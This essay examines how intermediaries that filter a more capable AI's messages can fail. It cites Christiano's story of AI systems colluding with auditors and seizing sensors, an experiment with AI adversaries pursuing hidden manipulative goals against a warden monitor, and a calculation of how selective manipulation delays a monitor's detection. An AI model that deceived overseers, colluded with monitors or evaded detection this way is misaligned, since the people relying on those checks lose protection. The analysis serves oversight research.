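# How intermediaries between humans and superhuman minds can be bribed, persuaded, reshaped or misused

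## Why put an intermediary between people and far more capable minds

An intermediary is a person, institution or AI system that stands between a powerful party and the people who have to deal with it, and decides what reaches those people and in what form. Court interpreters, food inspectors and spam filters all do this in some way. Several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed a similar arrangement for a future in which some minds are far more capable than human ones. A party that people trust would read such a mind's messages and filter or translate them before passing them on.

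The *source* is the superhuman mind or, in a present-day case, the stronger or supervised party whose messages or conduct the intermediary handles. The *people served* are the humans whose interests the intermediary is there to protect. The *controller* is whoever can instruct, retrain, pay or replace the intermediary. With an office spam filter, the source is anyone who sends mail, the people served are the employees, and the controller is the IT department or the firm that sells the filter. The controller and the people served are sometimes the same people, but often they are different, and this causes many problems.

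The proposal is meant for a world that humans share with digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that computer clocks already run millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind with roughly human abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than a person. Such minds could also copy themselves as fast as someone can supply hardware, and could soon outnumber humans. The paper is mostly about welfare and who gets the resources, but it leads to the practical problem of how to keep a policy that protects humans in force indefinitely when the humans are "outnumbered and outpaced". Any protection that depends on people continuing to want it could fail if someone talked them out of it.

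In a later list of tentative proposals, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that humans might be easy for powerful AIs to persuade, and equally easy for other humans who wield such AIs. The safeguards they suggest include limits on human exposure to extreme AI persuasion, such as requiring people to use "special interfaces or guardian AIs" when dealing with such systems or with surroundings the systems have heavily modified.

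### Why reading might be dangerous in itself

A message from a far more capable mind might harm people simply by being read, whereas most security thinking treats a message as harmless until the reader does something foolish with it. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, opens with two writers who share this worry. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, imagines a system that can find the most convincing argument for any conclusion, tailored to any audience. Once such systems exist, he thinks, nobody can join a discussion without risking their values "being hijacked". A writer who goes by Benquo asks whether most people already live in a world where taking arguments at face value is "a security vulnerability", and whether, without "trusted filters", they would sensibly ignore clever arguments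 and look only at whether the speaker seems friendly.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, a late 2021 post by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, makes a fuller proposal than either remark. Barnes, who credits many of the post's ideas to Carl Shulman, wants developers to build systems that can tell manipulative content from informative content, and individuals to use those systems to filter what they read. She thinks truthful filters can protect people who adopt them before persuasion becomes powerful, but that after some point of no return, whoever controls the persuasive systems can "co-opt" any attempt to check for truthfulness.

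Barnes expects machines to become this good at persuasion because it is easier to train than correct explanation. To train a system to persuade, a developer needs only to ask people afterwards whether they were persuaded, whereas training it to explain correctly requires experts who can check the explanation. She estimates that $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute persuasion conversations with people paid $20 an hour. Kokotajlo adds that some tactics work only after long refinement against one type of person. No human persuader has enough conversations to refine them, but an AI system might draw on millions.

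There are decent reasons to doubt the stronger versions of this. Barnes sets a demanding test for "highly competent" persuasion: a person who knows that the AI may lie and fake its evidence talks to it for as long as they like, and with probability of about one half comes away trusting it above other sources for the next few days. She gave a 15% chance that this would become technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range planning, and called her numbers "very made-up". Human ancestors who were easy to manipulate presumably did badly, so evolution should have left few easy tricks. Political canvassing, on her reading, has small effects if any. Kokotajlo does not expect AI to drive the world insane either; he expects defences to improve alongside the tools, and collective reasoning to get somewhat worse. (Researchers have since tried AI persuasion against expert humans,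 as "People who came to speak for a chatbot" recounts.)

Even if no AI can change someone's mind in ten words, a modest edge in persuasion is enough to make some people want an intermediary if they talk to the AI often. Barnes notes that personal time limits persuasion today, and that friends and partners probably shift people's views far more than any advertisement does. An AI that somebody talks to every day could have as much influence as a charismatic and opinionated spouse.

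### What an intermediary can do with a message

Suppose a source sends a city council a forty-page plan for rebuilding the power grid. The intermediary could handle the plan in several ways, some of which leave far more to its judgement than others.

The intermediary could give the council all forty pages, with notes in the margin where the argument looks suspect. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) built a present-day version in *LLM Wardens*, a "warden" model that watches a conversation between a user and another AI and sends the user private warnings. The warden cannot stop or change anything the other AI writes. With annotation, the council can compare each note with the text, but it is still fully exposed to that text.

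An intermediary that delays a plan until Friday makes a large choice if the vote is on Thursday. On paper, though, delay takes little more discretion, because the intermediary chooses only when the plan arrives.

Most people think of a filter as something that blocks, which is a yes-or-no decision. In the optimistic future that Barnes sketches, most people use browser extensions that remove advertisements and anything that doesn't come from a certified human or a certified truthful AI. A reader who sees only the filtered pages cannot tell whether the filter is careful or removes too much.

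An intermediary that summarises has to decide which considerations matter. Forethought's *Design Sketches*, a set of ideas for personal AI helpers, includes a "deep briefing" that gives a person facing a decision the main considerations and trade-offs, and lets them ask for more on any part. This option is useful, but the person can only ask about things the briefing mentions or that they already suspected.

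Translation goes further, since it keeps none of the original wording. Barnes suggests a tool that edits text and video to deliver the same ideas without the charisma, or "with less attractive actors". Somebody then has to decide what counts as charisma and what belongs to the idea. A photograph of a flooded hospital in the grid plan, for example, could well be both emotional pressure and evidence about flood risk.

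Finally, the intermediary could answer on the council's behalf, and negotiate, accept or refuse without asking. *Guardian Angels* (2026), an essay on the writer Gwern's website, proposes language models that each emulate a single user's values and preferences, partly for security against other models. A faithful stand-in could handle more messages than any person could read, and the person might see only the outcome.

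When an intermediary withholds more of the source's own words, those words have less influence on people, but people also have less material for checking the intermediary. Every option also assumes that the intermediary can recognise manipulation. "Wei Dai and Paul Christiano on whether a filter can recognise manipulation" covers their disagreement about this assumption.

### Capture, co-optation and drift

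*Capture* is the state in which an intermediary puts another party's interests above those of the people it serves, whatever the cause. It can happen openly. When a trade inspector resigns and joins the industry lobby, people can see that he has changed sides and can stop relying on him. *Co-optation* is capture in which the intermediary keeps its outward role and its users' trust while working for the source or a controller. It is more dangerous because the users keep acting on the intermediary's reports.

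*Drift* is a gradual change in an intermediary's judgement or values, whether or not anyone intends it. It may end in capture or stop well short of it. Barnes describes one way an AI assistant could drift without anyone meaning to corrupt it. Developers keep improving the assistant based on user feedback, and users give the highest ratings to compelling arguments for what they already believe. After some years, the assistant produces those arguments along with weak versions of the other side.

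It is hard to prevent all of this by building the intermediary carefully, because of the *capability gap*, the difference in skill between the source and the intermediary that has to judge it. Bostrom and Shulman consider a similar problem, in which two rivals want a "treaty bot", an AI that will enforce an agreement between them. If they build it together, one side may plant a hidden flaw that the other cannot detect. If the less skilled side designs it and the more skilled side inspects it, the less skilled side may be unable to design anything capable enough. The people served by an intermediary are in much the same position as the less skilled rival. They may be unable to build an intermediary that understands the source, or to inspect one that does.

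Bostrom and Shulman think that non-experts could come to rely on an AI through "human trust-chains", in which each person trusts some authority who can verify the system. This may be the best anyone can do, but each link in the chain is itself an intermediary, who may be influenced by whoever pays their salary.

### Four routes to failure

The simplest way to corrupt an intermediary is bribery. Suppose a couple buying a house hire a surveyor, and the seller pays the surveyor to leave the damp out of the report. The money is a *side payment*, meaning anything of value that the source gives the intermediary in return for a favourable report. The surveyor still knows the house is damp. Because bribery changes the report without changing the intermediary's judgement, it can work however skilled the intermediary is, provided the source has something the intermediary wants.

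An intermediary can be persuaded without being bribed. A school's purchasing officer might go to a supplier's demonstration intending to find faults in the product and come back sincerely recommending it. An investigation into her honesty would clear her. The capability gap matters most for persuasion, and AI intermediaries may be especially vulnerable because an attacker can practise on a copy of an AI but not on a copy of a person. *Persuasion Tools* describes an attacker who steals a copy of an AI and uses enormous computing power to search for a sequence of inputs that makes it agree to a request or "even switch sides in a conflict".

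Long exposure can change intermediaries even if no single argument persuades them. An ambassador who has spent ten years in one capital may explain his hosts to his own government more readily than he explains his government to them. A supervisor who reviewed his meetings one at a time would see nothing wrong with any of them.

The fourth route is misuse by the controller. For example, a newspaper's editor might follow the owner's instruction to drop a story about the owner's other business, though the source may have done nothing to influence the editor. Barnes describes a version of this in her pessimistic scenario, in which companies facing unwelcome regulation use their popular companion bots to win sympathy by having each bot tell its user that it fears modification or shutdown.

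These routes can combine. In the same scenario, marketers bribe AI providers to have their companions promote particular brands. The money goes to the provider, which controls the companion, and the companion itself gains nothing.

### Why the people served cannot see the failure

Suppose the source sends three messages, A, B and C. The intermediary passes on A, rewrites B and drops C.

```
source --[ A, B, C ]--> intermediary --[ A, rewritten B ]--> people served
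                             ^
                             |
                         controller
```

Perhaps C was a manipulative appeal and the intermediary did its job. Perhaps C was a warning that would have embarrassed the controller. The people served hold A and a rewritten B in either case. In terms of probability, what they see should change their suspicion only through this ratio:

odds of capture afterwards = odds of capture before × P(what they see | captured) / P(what they see | faithful)

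If a captured intermediary sends only reports that a faithful one would be about as likely to send, its users learn no more from a thousand reports than from the first about whether it has been captured. Such an intermediary is a *single point of failure*, a component whose failure alone defeats the whole protection.

Users sometimes discover that an intermediary has misled them, as when the grid fails in its first winter or somebody leaks message C. But an intermediary can be accurate wherever its users can check and still mislead them elsewhere, so its record on the questions they can check doesn't show that they can trust it on the rest. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes how people would come to trust an AI assistant because it is reliably right about daily matters where they know the truth. They would then turn to it on questions where they don't, and let it decide which news they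 see.

A second intermediary is the natural remedy, but it helps only to the extent that the two don't share a weakness. Safeguards that share one can fail together for the same reason, which is called *common-cause failure*. Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker who perfects an attack on one digital mind could use it on every exact copy, so a hundred identical intermediaries may protect little better than one. "Whether several intermediaries fail independently" covers this in more detail.

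### Evidence from weaker systems

Nobody has built an intermediary for a superhuman mind, so all the evidence on how one would fail is indirect. It comes from arguments, human institutions and AI systems far weaker than a superhuman mind.

The warden experiment is about as close as anyone has come to testing the basic idea. Wachowiak and colleagues had 120 people make decisions, such as whom to hire or which of three funds to buy, while talking to an AI. In two of each person's four scenarios, the AI had a hidden goal. The adversarial broker, for instance, pushed a poor fund with a high fee. Without a warden, these AIs achieved their goal 65.4% of the time. With one, they did so 30.4% of the time, even though the warden was a weaker model than the adversary. The reduction was statistically significant in three scenarios but not in the hiring one.

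In the team's larger simulations, with AI models in place of the human users, the adversary succeeded in 34.7% of runs without a warden, 13.5% with a weak warden and 10.8% with a warden as capable as itself. These results are encouraging for small capability gaps. But the weak and strong models came from the same commercial families, and the figures don't show how the adversary's success rate would change if the source were far beyond anything the intermediary could follow.

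The warden also made people warier of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, the share of users who made the appropriate choice fell by 8.6 percentage points on average with a warden present. In the investment scenario, the warden sometimes treated a benign broker's interest in the best expected return as a sign of manipulation. Users still rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5. So even an uncaptured warden could turn some people away from good decisions while keeping their trust, and a captured one would presumably do so on purpose. The experiment did not test a captured warden, because its adversaries were trying only to influence the user's choice and were not given the task of winning over the warden.

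## Wei Dai and Paul Christiano on whether a filter can recognise manipulation

An intermediary must be able to recognise manipulation to screen it out. Paul Christiano and Wei Dai debated whether an AI system could do this, in the comments under a short story that Christiano published in 2021. Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want), thought that a filter about as capable as the attacker could recognise a manipulative message, at least in principle. Dai, whose fear of arguments tailored to hijack a reader's values came up earlier, had trouble seeing how this would work in a conversation about morality, where people have no agreed test for telling a sound argument from a persuasive bad one. Neither had a filter to test, but their arguments are specific enough to model with numbers.

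### The watchdogs in Christiano's story

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), machine-learning systems take over factories, investment and defence, until people can no longer follow the details and instead judge everything by results. Some intermediaries fail early on. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and its owner gets an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications that would have reported the loss. People respond sensibly by penalising systems whose fraud comes to light later, watching the city by satellite as well, and auditing the auditors. The systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually recognise as fraud.

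This training does nothing about fraud that people never recognise. As the economy gets harder to understand, the story's watchdogs, whose job is to explain what people should be afraid of, gradually become useless. They can always come up with something frightening, and people can't tell the real warnings from the bogus ones. Some auditors report that all is well, while more sceptical ones always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in a way humans would understand. Because the sceptical auditors report a problem whatever is happening, people learn nothing from their warnings and stop listening. In the end the machines seize the sensors and data centres without any report showing it.

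One reader asked why some inspector system wouldn't expose the plot to earn a reward. Christiano answered that the plot would have to consist of plans that don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. This is a problem for any intermediary that only annotates, because its notes help only readers who can follow them.

Dai raised a different objection to the story, asking why everyone in it doesn't go insane first, with nations, political factions and individuals all aiming AI-powered propaganda at each other. Christiano replied that the AI systems in the story are still aligned enough to defend people, so by the time such propaganda is dangerous, most people never encounter it. Dai asked how anyone could avoid it without retreating into a bubble with trusted AIs and humans and blocking all outside communication.

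### A reader with a filter in front

Christiano answered by describing his own life in such a world. He would ignore messages from strangers, because there would be far more messages than today and human attention would be worth more. Attackers usually couldn't force information in front of him, just as they usually can't force a bullet into him. Automated systems would look at most messages first and tell him what effect each was meant to have, so he could decide whether to read it and how to respond.

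Christiano thought these systems could work out a message's intended effect because the attacker has to work it out too. If a manipulator can predict that a message will probably lead him to do something for a reason he wouldn't endorse, a similarly smart defender can predict it too. He later made the general claim, referred to here as the parity claim, that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one.

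He wrote that the claim is clearest when the attacker generates many messages and sends the one that seems most likely to work. Suppose the attacker's model predicts that a typical draft has a 5% chance of getting Paul to lend money to a stranger, but draft 212 has a 40% chance, so the attacker sends draft 212. If Paul's filter has an equally good model of Paul, it also predicts a 40% chance for that draft, which is a good reason to examine it more closely.

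It is less clear whether a filter can recognise manipulation when an attacker builds the message in some other way. Somebody who plants a flaw in a long contract knows where it is, while the lawyer on the other side has to search every clause. Christiano acknowledged a version of this disadvantage when he wrote that the defender occupies "the position of the interior", meaning that it must guard against every line of attack while the attacker needs only one. He thought the defender also had structural advantages.

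Money is one of these advantages. Christiano expected that people who wanted him to read something would normally put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, where harm means what he would judge harmful on reflection. The filter then doesn't have to catch an attack in time, or catch it often. For an attack to lose money on average, the deposit has to exceed

gain from a successful attack / chance that someone catches it

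If a manipulation is worth $1,000 to the sender and one in fifty is caught, the deposit has to exceed $50,000. A friend who wants to send an article would have to put down the same amount. If courts wrongly punish one honest message in a thousand, each honest message costs its sender $50 on average. As the chance of being caught falls towards zero, the required deposit grows without limit. Deposits then have the same weakness as the penalties for fraud in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, because both depend on someone eventually recognising the harm.

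Christiano didn't claim that this would protect everybody. He expected some people to be much more careful than others, as they are with computer security. The people who are easiest to manipulate would in some sense stop influencing the future for a while, but he expected many of them to regain influence later, for instance through states that still cared about their welfare. Overall, he thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though it didn't seem particularly hard in principle.

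### Dai's long conversation

Dai then described an attack in which he tells his AI assistant to talk to Paul in his name, perhaps for a very long time. The assistant's goal is to maximise the chance that Paul comes to believe some religion, ideology or moral theory and spreads it to his friends. It writes messages that Dai might well have written himself, and tries to keep Paul's filter from flagging anything. Dai asked how the filter would distinguish this from a normal conversation between two people about what is right, and asked for an example of a sentence the filter might say to Paul.

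Christiano asked for a more concrete attack and offered remedies for two simple attacks. If a message leads Paul to a false conclusion, the filter explains the error. If it threatens him, the filter helps him carry out whatever policy he prefers for dealing with threats. Neither remedy helps much with Dai's case, because the assistant threatens nobody, and its false claims, if it makes any, are philosophical ones that Paul and his AI can't show to be false. Dai thought they could detect such errors only if somebody had solved "metaphilosophy", by which he meant knowing which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions about philosophical problems.

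The parity claim covers two different tasks, predicting that a message will change Paul's mind and deciding whether it should. An attacker needs only the prediction, and Dai has argued elsewhere, much as Barnes did, that this makes manipulation the easier skill to train. A defender could presumably learn to make the same prediction from the same data, but it would also need to know which changes of mind Paul would endorse, and the data don't contain that.

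In a separate discussion, another commenter suggested to Dai that the filter could work without this knowledge. It could warn the reader that a letter looks one-sided and that other persuasive arguments exist, or even that a different letter would have convinced him of the opposite, and then ask whether he still wanted to read this one. Dai replied that bad counterarguments persuade people too. A capable AI will therefore always find some persuasive argument on the other side, whether or not the letter is honest, and the reader can't safely look at the counterarguments either. The warning would then be true of every letter, much like the watchdogs' warnings in the story.

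Christiano said he had misunderstood which attack they were discussing. He had been thinking of people going about their ordinary business, while Dai was thinking of people trying to answer hard moral questions together while some of them sabotaged the process. In Christiano's scenario, people postpone most of their moral deliberation until after the period of very fast technological change. Until then, they could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good. He was unsure people would wait. They might keep arguing on the internet and instruct their AIs not to protect them from the effects of those arguments, and this worried him more than whether communities could learn to trust each other again.

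Waiting seems reasonable for a short emergency, but people who live permanently among far more capable minds can't postpone moral questions in the same way, because they soon have to decide things like what they owe to digital minds. In an essay on keeping deliberation separate from competition, Christiano wrote that persuasion doesn't belong clearly to either. People need each other's arguments to reach good conclusions, but those conversations also let them manipulate each other. He didn't think that AI systems which faithfully try to do what their users want would solve this, and he wasn't sure it had a clean solution. Two groups could separate and deliberate on their own for a long time, but each would then have to wonder whether the other had become hostile in the meantime.

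### The simple case with X, X' and X''

Dai also asked how an AI could compute how far a message pulls somebody away from ideal deliberation. Christiano answered with a simple case that has three quantities:

- X is the judgement that Paul would reach after some idealised process of deliberation.
- X' is the judgement that he actually reaches, living in society and reading his messages.
- X'' is his AI's best guess about X, which it forms after seeing X' and then acts on.

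The AI cares about X but can't observe it. An attacker sends Paul a message M designed to distort X', hoping that X'' will follow.

Christiano concluded that if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, seeing X' and seeing that the attacker sent M can't push X'' in any direction the attacker could have predicted. He also concluded that if reading M moves X' in a direction the attacker could predict, the AI knows that X' has become less informative about X.

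The first conclusion follows from the rules of probability. If a reasoner could predict which way some evidence would move its estimate on average, it should have moved the estimate already. An attacker who knows no more than the AI can't predict the direction either.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question is whether AI systems should be able to own land. Both the AI and the attacker think it 50% likely that Paul would say yes after ideal deliberation. Left alone, Paul gives the same answer as he would after ideal deliberation 80% of the time, whether that answer is yes or no. The attacker sends an essay in favour. After reading it, Paul says yes 95% of the time if yes is the ideal answer, and 80% of the time if it isn't. Overall, he says yes 87.5% of the time.

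| What the AI believes about the essay | Its estimate that X is yes, if Paul says yes | Its estimate if Paul says no | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no effect | 80% | 20% | 72.5% |
| It wins Paul over in 50% of the cases where no is the ideal answer | 66% | 9% | 58% |
| It wins him over in 80% of those cases, which is correct | 54% | 20% | 50% |

The AI in the bottom row hardly reacts when Paul says yes, because it knows he would probably have said so anyway. Its average estimate stays at 50%, so the attacker gains nothing by sending the essay. The AI in the top row takes Paul's answer at face value, and the attacker moves its estimate by 22.5 points on average. The AI in the middle row knows the essay is persuasive but underestimates how persuasive it is, so it corrects for only part of the effect, and the attacker still moves its estimate by about 8 points on average.

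Even the bottom row protects only the AI's decisions. Paul has still read the essay and usually believes it. His AI must then act on a guess that differs from what he says he wants. Somebody who controlled the AI could use the same procedure to ignore Paul whenever his opinions were inconvenient.

Christiano listed three complications. The first is that nobody has a definition of the ideal process. The second is that, for an AI, deferring to Paul is quite different from treating his opinion as evidence about X. The third is that other people's behaviour is also evidence about X, so an attacker may know something about those people that the defender doesn't. Christiano first thought Dai was worried about one of the first two, but came to think that Dai's conversation was an example of the third.

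### How many messages it takes to notice a pattern

Christiano then gave a simple version of Dai's attack. The attacker drafts a few things that a human might plausibly say, and sends whichever one most raises Paul's estimate of the favoured conclusion. Every message is natural, and if nobody selected among them, the conversation would lead somewhere Paul would endorse. With selection, the errors all push in the same direction and compound. An equally capable defender can see that each message favours the conclusion, but at first it can't tell whether this is chance. Christiano argued that after a few messages it would notice the consistent direction of the errors, and would treat the next such message as particularly harmful.

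The following numbers, which come from neither man, illustrate how many messages "a few" might be. Each natural message has a score for how strongly it pushes Paul towards the conclusion. The scores of unselected messages are assumed to be independent and to follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker writes two drafts of each message and sends the more persuasive one. The larger of two such scores averages 1/√π, or about 0.56, so this mild selection shifts the average message by 0.56 standard deviations.

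The average score of n unselected messages varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The shift therefore stands three standard deviations above what the defender expects (a three-sigma pattern, which chance alone would produce about once in 740 tries) when

0.56 × √n = 3

This gives n of about 28.3, so a defender that scores messages exactly as the attacker does needs about 29 messages for a roughly even chance of crossing the three-sigma line. It needs about 52 for a 90% chance.

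A weaker defender scores the messages less accurately. If its scores correlate with the attacker's at r, it measures only r times the shift and so needs 28.3/r² messages.

| Correlation with the attacker's scores | Shift that the defender sees | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 114 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 315 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 2,828 |

With ten messages a day, the equal defender notices in three days, and the defender with a correlation of 0.3 in about a month. A month may be good enough, depending on what Paul decides in the meantime. Nobody knows what the correlation would be between a superhuman source and any intermediary that people could build today. (For what a much smaller gap does in practice, see "Agents outmatched by stronger agents in Anthropic's Project Deal".)

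An attacker can delay detection by selecting only one message in ten and sending an ordinary draft the other nine times. The average shift then falls to 0.056, and the equal defender needs about 2,800 messages to see the pattern. By then about 280 selected messages have got through, compared with 29 for an attacker that selects every message. The defender with a correlation of 0.3 needs over 31,000 messages, which takes more than eight years at ten a day.

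### Knowing what an honest conversation looks like

I calculated all of these numbers assuming that the defender knows the average score of unselected messages. I set that average to 0 above, but a real filter has to estimate it.

Suppose the defender tries to learn the average from messages it knows to be honest. With equal numbers of honest and suspect messages, the equal defender needs about 57 of each. With fewer than 29 honest messages, it can never reach three sigma, however many suspect ones it collects, because its uncertainty about the baseline is too large. The defender with a correlation of 0.3 needs at least 315 honest messages to succeed at all. The filter might use old letters to check a human friend, but every existing message from a superhuman source came from the party under suspicion.

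Old letters may not settle the question either. If the friend has recently learned something that really does support the conclusion, honest messages about it would also lean towards the conclusion, and the filter would detect the same shift. Christiano conceded this. A defender as capable as the attacker can tell which of two messages favours the conclusion more. But the defender hasn't seen the drafts the attacker discarded, so it can't tell whether the discussion leans one way because the attacker selected the messages or because the evidence leans that way.

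Christiano thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know but the user and his AI don't, or when the user wants his AI to defer to a process that involves other people. Two friends with good AI assistants may face fairly few such questions. But with a superhuman source, they include most of the questions that matter, since people would listen to it mainly because it knows things that they and their intermediary don't.

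### When the filter's expectations decide what people can say

Dai had guessed early in the exchange that a filter would have to rely on expectations of this kind. His filter would model what he might naturally say if he were uncompromised, and treat anything outside that range, or at its edges, as a sign that an AI-powered attack had compromised him. Because people also change their minds for good reasons, the model would have to predict which new opinions he might come to hold without being compromised.

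Dai then imagined changing his mind in a direction the model didn't expect. Before he tells Paul, his own AI warns him that Paul's filter will become more suspicious, and that Paul may block him now or later. It asks whether he still wants to send the message. Many people would probably decide it wasn't worth it. Moral progress would then depend more on what the filters expect and let through than on what people think.

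If someone in England in 1700, when few people there called for an end to slavery, had built such a filter from the opinions of respectable people, a neighbour who became an abolitionist would have looked compromised. If several neighbours had done so after reading the same pamphlet, the statistical evidence against them would have been even stronger, because their opinions had all shifted in the same direction. The filter would have correctly traced the change to the pamphlet but misclassified the change as an attack.

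Dai worried that a filter like this would make it harder for people to improve it, even if they noticed it was too narrow. To improve the models, people have to discuss them with others, and the filter can't distinguish those who sincerely want better models from attackers trying to alter them. A mistake in the first version could then be locked in without anybody wanting it. He also feared that people would ask their AIs to protect them from "value drift" when neither they nor the AIs could tell drift from philosophical progress. Some communities may even want a filter that shuts out unwelcome ideas, a use of AI discussed in "How xAI changed what Grok tells its users".

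Christiano had a different kind of filter in mind. He would rather look directly at the effects of a message than model the speaker and estimate whether someone had compromised him. But he agreed that for Dai's long conversation, his own proposal "is going to look a lot like what you wrote". The remaining difference, as he saw it, was that his defender could object to what is actually wrong with a message without having to flag the speaker as corrupted.

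That would help the abolitionist neighbour considerably, because he could answer an objection to his argument more easily than a suspicion about his mind. But it works only where the filter can find what is wrong with an argument. Where it can't, the filter has to rely on the pattern, and therefore on its own expectations about what honest people would say, which involve the philosophical questions Dai originally asked about.

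Christiano wanted people to keep enough control to go on deciding what is right as they grow. He thought this was less likely to lock in a wrong answer than building an AI to reach the right conclusions for them. He accepted that a protected civilisation might still fail to develop as it wanted, and might have to decide which kinds of change count as undesirable drift, but he regarded this as largely separate from the alignment problem. The two are hard to separate for an intermediary, because a filter that blocks or flags messages about morality is already making some of those decisions about drift.

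### When the intermediary is weaker than the source

Christiano's argument about selection assumes a defender with parity, and he wrote that without parity they would have to return to issues they had set aside. So the argument gives no guarantee for an intermediary weaker than its source, though it doesn't prove that such an intermediary is useless. A weaker filter can still catch a threat, a false statement it can check, or any manipulation whose effect it can predict. This fits the warden experiment, where the weaker model could itself compare the funds on offer.

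A weaker filter lets through whatever the source can predict and the filter can't. In the land example, that was the 8 points the AI failed to correct for. The AI would see no obvious sign in the conversation that it had missed them, because it would already have subtracted anything it could work out. Collecting more messages doesn't help if the intermediary is also wrong about what honest messages look like.

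The simple case also assumes that M influences Paul without affecting his AI's judgement, but an intermediary has to read the message too. In the discussion about one-sided letters, the commenter more hopeful than Dai conceded that the reader has no protection if a letter also persuades the AI and the AI knows of no counterarguments. He saw no reason to expect this. There is a fairly clear reason when the source is far more capable than the intermediary, because the source could choose arguments whose flaws the intermediary can't find.

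An intermediary as capable as the source would meet the condition in Christiano's argument, but the people it serves might be unable to inspect it, which was also the problem with the treaty bot.

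## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and the price of a bribe

Even an intermediary that recognises manipulation perfectly may protect nobody, because the source can pay it to keep quiet. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where economists changed who hired and paid a group of pollution auditors and then checked how honest their reports became.

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose the auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. So the plant was the source, but also in effect the auditor's controller, because it could hire someone else the next year if it disliked the readings.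 The people served were the public, who relied on the regulator, which relied on the auditor.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment with the regulator.

### How the plants bought their readings

The old system had several safeguards, but it still let plants choose and pay their own auditors. Audit teams needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors whose reports it found inaccurate.

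The fees were suspiciously low. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer report on the trial, puts the average payment at about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $510 at the time. A thorough audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants both told the researchers that some reports sold for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors probably never took all the measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

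To find out how false the reports were, the researchers sent technical staff from independent engineering colleges to do back-checks, measuring pollution again soon after the auditors had. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from J-PAL, the research centre that ran the trial, gives the results for particulate matter, the soot and dust from factory chimneys. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks showed that 59% did.

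Most of the false readings were just below the limit, which was probably safest, because a reading there satisfies the regulator and is more believable than a very low one.

Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator reviewed them mostly as a formality. The industry tried unsuccessfully in court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on them.

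An auditor's side payment could be the job itself and the prospect of getting it again the next year, so no cash bribe was needed.

### What happened when the plants no longer chose

The trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. The new arrangement differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
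- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of a proper audit and a small profit.
- The engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' visits. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audit reports falsely put a plant's pollution within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The particulate matter readings show both the improvement and the remaining problem. "Just below the limit" here means between 75% and 100% of it.

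| Arrangement | Plants just below the limit, according to auditors | Plants just below the limit, according to back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants choose and pay their auditors | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central payment and checks | 39% | 14% |

Some auditors worked under both arrangements during the same period, and they reported more accurately at the plants that hadn't hired them. So the new arrangement didn't work merely by attracting better auditors. Testing these auditors for competence or good character would have revealed little about which of their reports to believe, because the same auditor could be fairly honest at one plant and dishonest at another.

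Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants with the new arrangement than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from each other). The dirtiest plants made the reductions, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for the worst polluters.

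The trial tested the changes largely as a package, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the back-checks. The engineering colleges made most of the final pollution measurements, so the results depend on their honesty. Duflo and colleagues thought these large and mostly non-profit institutions cared more about their reputations than the auditors did and had less reason to distort results to win business.

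Honest reports helped because somebody could act on them. In a second experiment, retired regulatory staff inspected a random half of a larger sample of plants more often, which raised the average from 1.39 to 3.14 inspections a year. The regulator then cited these plants for violations more than twice as often, but didn't impose significantly more of the costly penalties. In the preliminary analysis, pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no change. They suggested that the regulator may already have known which plants polluted most.

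The audit reform was fairly cheap. The researchers estimated that proper audits would cost an extra $400 per plant per year, and back-checks another $180. They valued the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per plant, using the charges that China and Colombia impose on polluters, but they called this estimate tentative and couldn't rule out that the reform had no net benefit.

### What honesty has to pay

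In 1986, Jean Tirole published what is now economists' standard model of an inspector who might collude with the party under inspection. His earlier working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), describes a principal who hires a supervisor to watch an agent. In one example, a factory owner can't see how many of a worker's pieces are faulty, so she asks an engineer to inspect a sample and report back.

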